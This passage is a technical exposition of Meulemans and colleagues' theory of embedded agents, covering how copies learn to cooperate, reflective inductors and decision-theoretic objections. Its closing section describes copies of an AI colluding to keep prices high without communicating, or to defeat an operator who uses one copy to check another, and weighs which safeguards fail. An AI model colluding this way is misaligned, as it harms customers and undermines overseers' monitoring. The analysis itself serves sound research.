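The main convergence theorem concerns the same kind of repeated game as Kalai and Lehrer's and has two conditions, the grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. The second is harder to satisfy here because the agent's beliefs must give weight to its own actual policy as well as the others'. That policy depends on the agent's prior, so changing the prior can also change the policy it has to include. If both conditions hold, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents are in an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium.

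Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium. Suppose each agent assigns probability $1-\eta$ to both cooperating and $\eta$ to both defecting. In the limit as $\eta$ goes to zero, each agent is certain that both will cooperate, but still believes that if it defected, the other would too. Cooperating is the best response to that belief, and when both agents cooperate, the outcome confirms the part of the belief that they can observe.

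Agents in a subjective embedded equilibrium may disagree about what would happen if one of them acted differently. An embedded equilibrium removes this disagreement by giving them a common distribution $q$ over universes consistent with the known relations between the agents, such as "both run the same program". Each agent uses the true probabilities for actions its real policy sometimes takes, and $q$ for actions it never takes. If the other agents' policies are held fixed under $q$, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium when the agents are exact copies under $q$.

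Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does. Kalai and Lehrer's link between subjective and Nash equilibria therefore has no full counterpart here. Meulemans and colleagues recover a version of it by assuming that all agents start from the same beliefs. Under that assumption, play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

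Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium for one-shot games inspired the embedded equilibrium. It is a joint probability distribution over all agents' actions. Each action's expected payoff is calculated conditional on the agent taking it, and every action the agent might take must have the highest such payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 3/8, and the two mixed outcomes each have probability 1/8. A player who cooperates then expects the other to cooperate with probability 3/4, and one who defects expects this with probability 1/4, but both have an expected payoff of 1.5. Two players who choose independently cannot produce this distribution, so it becomes an embedded equilibrium only if they first receive correlated private signals.

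Aumann's correlated equilibrium also uses such signals, but it cannot justify cooperation in this game because a player who considers ignoring its signal assumes that the others will still follow theirs.

### How copies learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other having the same policy, and $1-\alpha$ to the two policies being independent draws from one prior over deterministic policies. The agents care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. They share a prior and a tie-breaking rule, so they are in fact copies and always act alike, although neither knows this.

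Suppose they have both defected for $k$ rounds. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects $k$ times in a row against an opponent who does the same. If the agents are copies, a single draw explains the behaviour of both. If they are independent, it takes two. The probability that they are copies is therefore

$$c_k=\frac{\alpha\,m_k}{\alpha\,m_k+(1-\alpha)\,m_k^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

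If the other agent is a copy, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting. If it is independent, cooperating earns 1 less. The agent therefore cooperates once it is more than 50 per cent sure that it faces a copy, which means once $\alpha>m_k/(1+m_k)$. As the rounds pass, $m_k$ falls towards $m$, the prior probability of a policy that always defects against defection. The agents end up cooperating if

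$$\alpha>\frac{m}{1+m},$$

and otherwise they defect forever.

For example, suppose 10 per cent of the prior weight is on policies that never stop defecting, and half of the remaining weight drops out in each round. The threshold for $\alpha$ is then $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09.

| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Belief in a copy if $\alpha=0.2$ | Belief in a copy if $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
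| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.1 | cooperates from round 4 | 0.34 |

With $\alpha=0.2$, the agents defect three times and then cooperate forever, because their matching defections convince them that they are alike. With $\alpha=0.05$, they never become sure enough to cooperate. If an opponent that is not a copy matches the agent for a while and then defects when the agent cooperates, the agent loses 1 in that round. The mismatch also proves that the opponent is not a copy, so the agent defects from then on.

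The neat threshold depends on the payoffs in the paper's appendix, which are the ones in the table for the twin prisoner's dilemma. Call the payoffs $T$ for defecting alone, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating alone, and let $x$ be the chance that an independent opponent would cooperate next. In general, the agent cooperates if

$$c\,(R-P)>(1-c)\big[x\,(T-R)+(1-x)(P-S)\big].$$

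In the appendix all three differences equal 1, so $x$ drops out and the condition becomes $c>1/2$. If the payoff for defecting alone were 10 instead of 3 and $x$ were 1/2, the agent would have to be about 82 per cent sure. The formula $m/(1+m)$ therefore does not hold for copies in general, although a threshold of this kind exists whenever mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

### The Reflective Universal Inductor

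In that example, the grain of truth holds because the agents' final behaviour is simple enough to be in their prior. A rich class of universes needs a predictor that can handle universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and reflective oracles provide one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents built on such an oracle belong to their own class of universes, and that several such agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium with correlated private information, even in environments they do not know.

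Their alternative is the Reflective Universal Inductor. It is a weighted mixture $\rho$ of all programs of a certain kind, each of which may ask whether the mixture's own probability for the next bit is greater than some number:

$$\text{is }\rho(b\mid h)>p\,?$$

If the two are equal, the answer may be random, which prevents contradictions as it does for a reflective oracle. A program can estimate the probability to within 0.001 by asking about ten successive questions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every suitable prior, but it is unclear whether each prior has only one.

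| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | The output of any one program | The prediction of the whole mixture |
| Programs that get stuck | The oracle may assign the missing probability to either output | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents have the same one |
| Queries | No limit | For each output bit, a limit set before the first query |
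| Planning | Can look infinitely far ahead | Looks a finite number of steps ahead |

The inductor is closer to the mixture behind AIXI, because stuck programs cannot affect its predictions arbitrarily, but it requires the restrictions on queries and priors. Agents that use the inductor still converge to an approximate equilibrium if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time. An agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may never reach a best response, even when its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

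Both constructions are incomputable and require all agents to share one oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call the result "precomputed consistency", since the oracle fixes in advance how the agents' predictions fit together. They expect any practical approximation to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the theory would still hold.

### What the prior has to supply

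Whether the agents cooperate depends on their prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent behaves like an ordinary dualistic one if its prior treats its own policy and its environment as independent. In repeated games between such agents, the classical convergence to Nash equilibrium holds again.

They reply that a preference for simplicity favours similarity, because a universe with two copies of one program takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different programs of the same size. They also prove that policy and environment are never independent under AIXI's kind of prior, whichever universal computer defines the prior, and that some pairs have an arbitrarily high similarity $S$.

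This answers the objection that belief in similarity is an arbitrary addition, but it does not show that agents with such a prior will cooperate. A program of 1,000 bits has one exact copy but an enormous number of other possible partners, whose combined weight may exceed the copy's. $\alpha$ also still depends on the choice of universal computer, which in the repeated game can determine whether the agents cooperate or defect forever.

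Beliefs about actions that an agent never takes are an even weaker point. If the agents do not know the reward function, beliefs like those in the dogmatic prior can make any set of deterministic policies a subjective embedded equilibrium in any environment. The concept by itself therefore rules out no deterministic behaviour in that setting. Treating actions as evidence can make the problem worse, because the agent may take deviating itself as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

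Meulemans and colleagues suggest exploration, such as Thompson sampling, but acknowledge that it can be dangerous and leave adapting it to their agents for later work. Exploration also threatens the cooperation they want to explain. Suppose two cooperating copies each defect at random in 1 per cent of rounds, independently of each other. Each will learn that when it defects, the other still cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Defecting then earns an average of 2.98, and cooperating only 1.98. The definition of an embedded equilibrium now requires the true probabilities in place of $q$, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. It would survive if the copies drew the same random numbers and so explored in the same rounds.

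### The case for defection

A causal decision theorist accepts that copies act alike but denies that this is a reason to cooperate, because the agent's choice does not cause its twin's, and defecting raises the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the twin does. Even in the model of Meulemans and colleagues, the players' actions in each round of the repeated game are independent given the past within any one universe. The actions are linked only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

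Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory suits an agent that intervenes in a system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of how the universe unfolds, so treating its choice as an outside intervention discards evidence and makes predictions worse. They add that their approach avoids the contradiction that functional decision theory has to suppose when it asks what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. In their approach, the agent is uncertain which program it is running, so it can consider several outputs without contradiction.

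The reply about prediction is only partly convincing. A causal theorist can forecast the twin's behaviour just as accurately, but does not count that behaviour as an effect of the choice. Better forecasts cannot settle the dispute, which is about which comparison should guide action. As in Newcomb's problem, a designer who accepts causal theory but expects copies of an agent to meet should still build agents that cooperate.

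Cooperation in a program game is also compatible with causal decision theory, because the opponent reads the agent's program before acting, and so the choice of program affects the opponent's action. When agents only resemble each other, one agent's choice has no such causal effect on the other's action.

An agent can also reach cooperation through a false causal belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that does not know the rules of the game and gives some prior weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its every move. When it plays against its twin, the evidence supports this hypothesis, and if the prior weight is high enough, both agents come to cooperate, each believing that its cooperation causes the other's. In games with unknown rules, ordinary subjective equilibria therefore permit everything that subjective embedded equilibria do.

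### Cooperation at other people's expense

In game theory, cooperation benefits the players but not necessarily anyone else. Two sellers choosing between a high and a low price can face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and if they cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. Each mechanism that lets copies cooperate would also let pricing programs keep prices high without exchanging messages. Meulemans and colleagues see coordination with little communication as a possible benefit of deploying many agents built on shared models, but the same ability is a risk for an operator who uses one copy to check another's work.

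Some safeguards against collusion would work only against the simpler mechanisms. Giving every seller a differently written program would stop CliqueBots from cooperating, but FairBots could still prove that the others will cooperate. Keeping the code secret would stop both, but not agents that infer their similarity from matching behaviour. In the repeated game, a designer could prevent cooperation by giving the agents a prior with a low enough $\alpha$, but this would also prevent the cooperation that benefits everyone.
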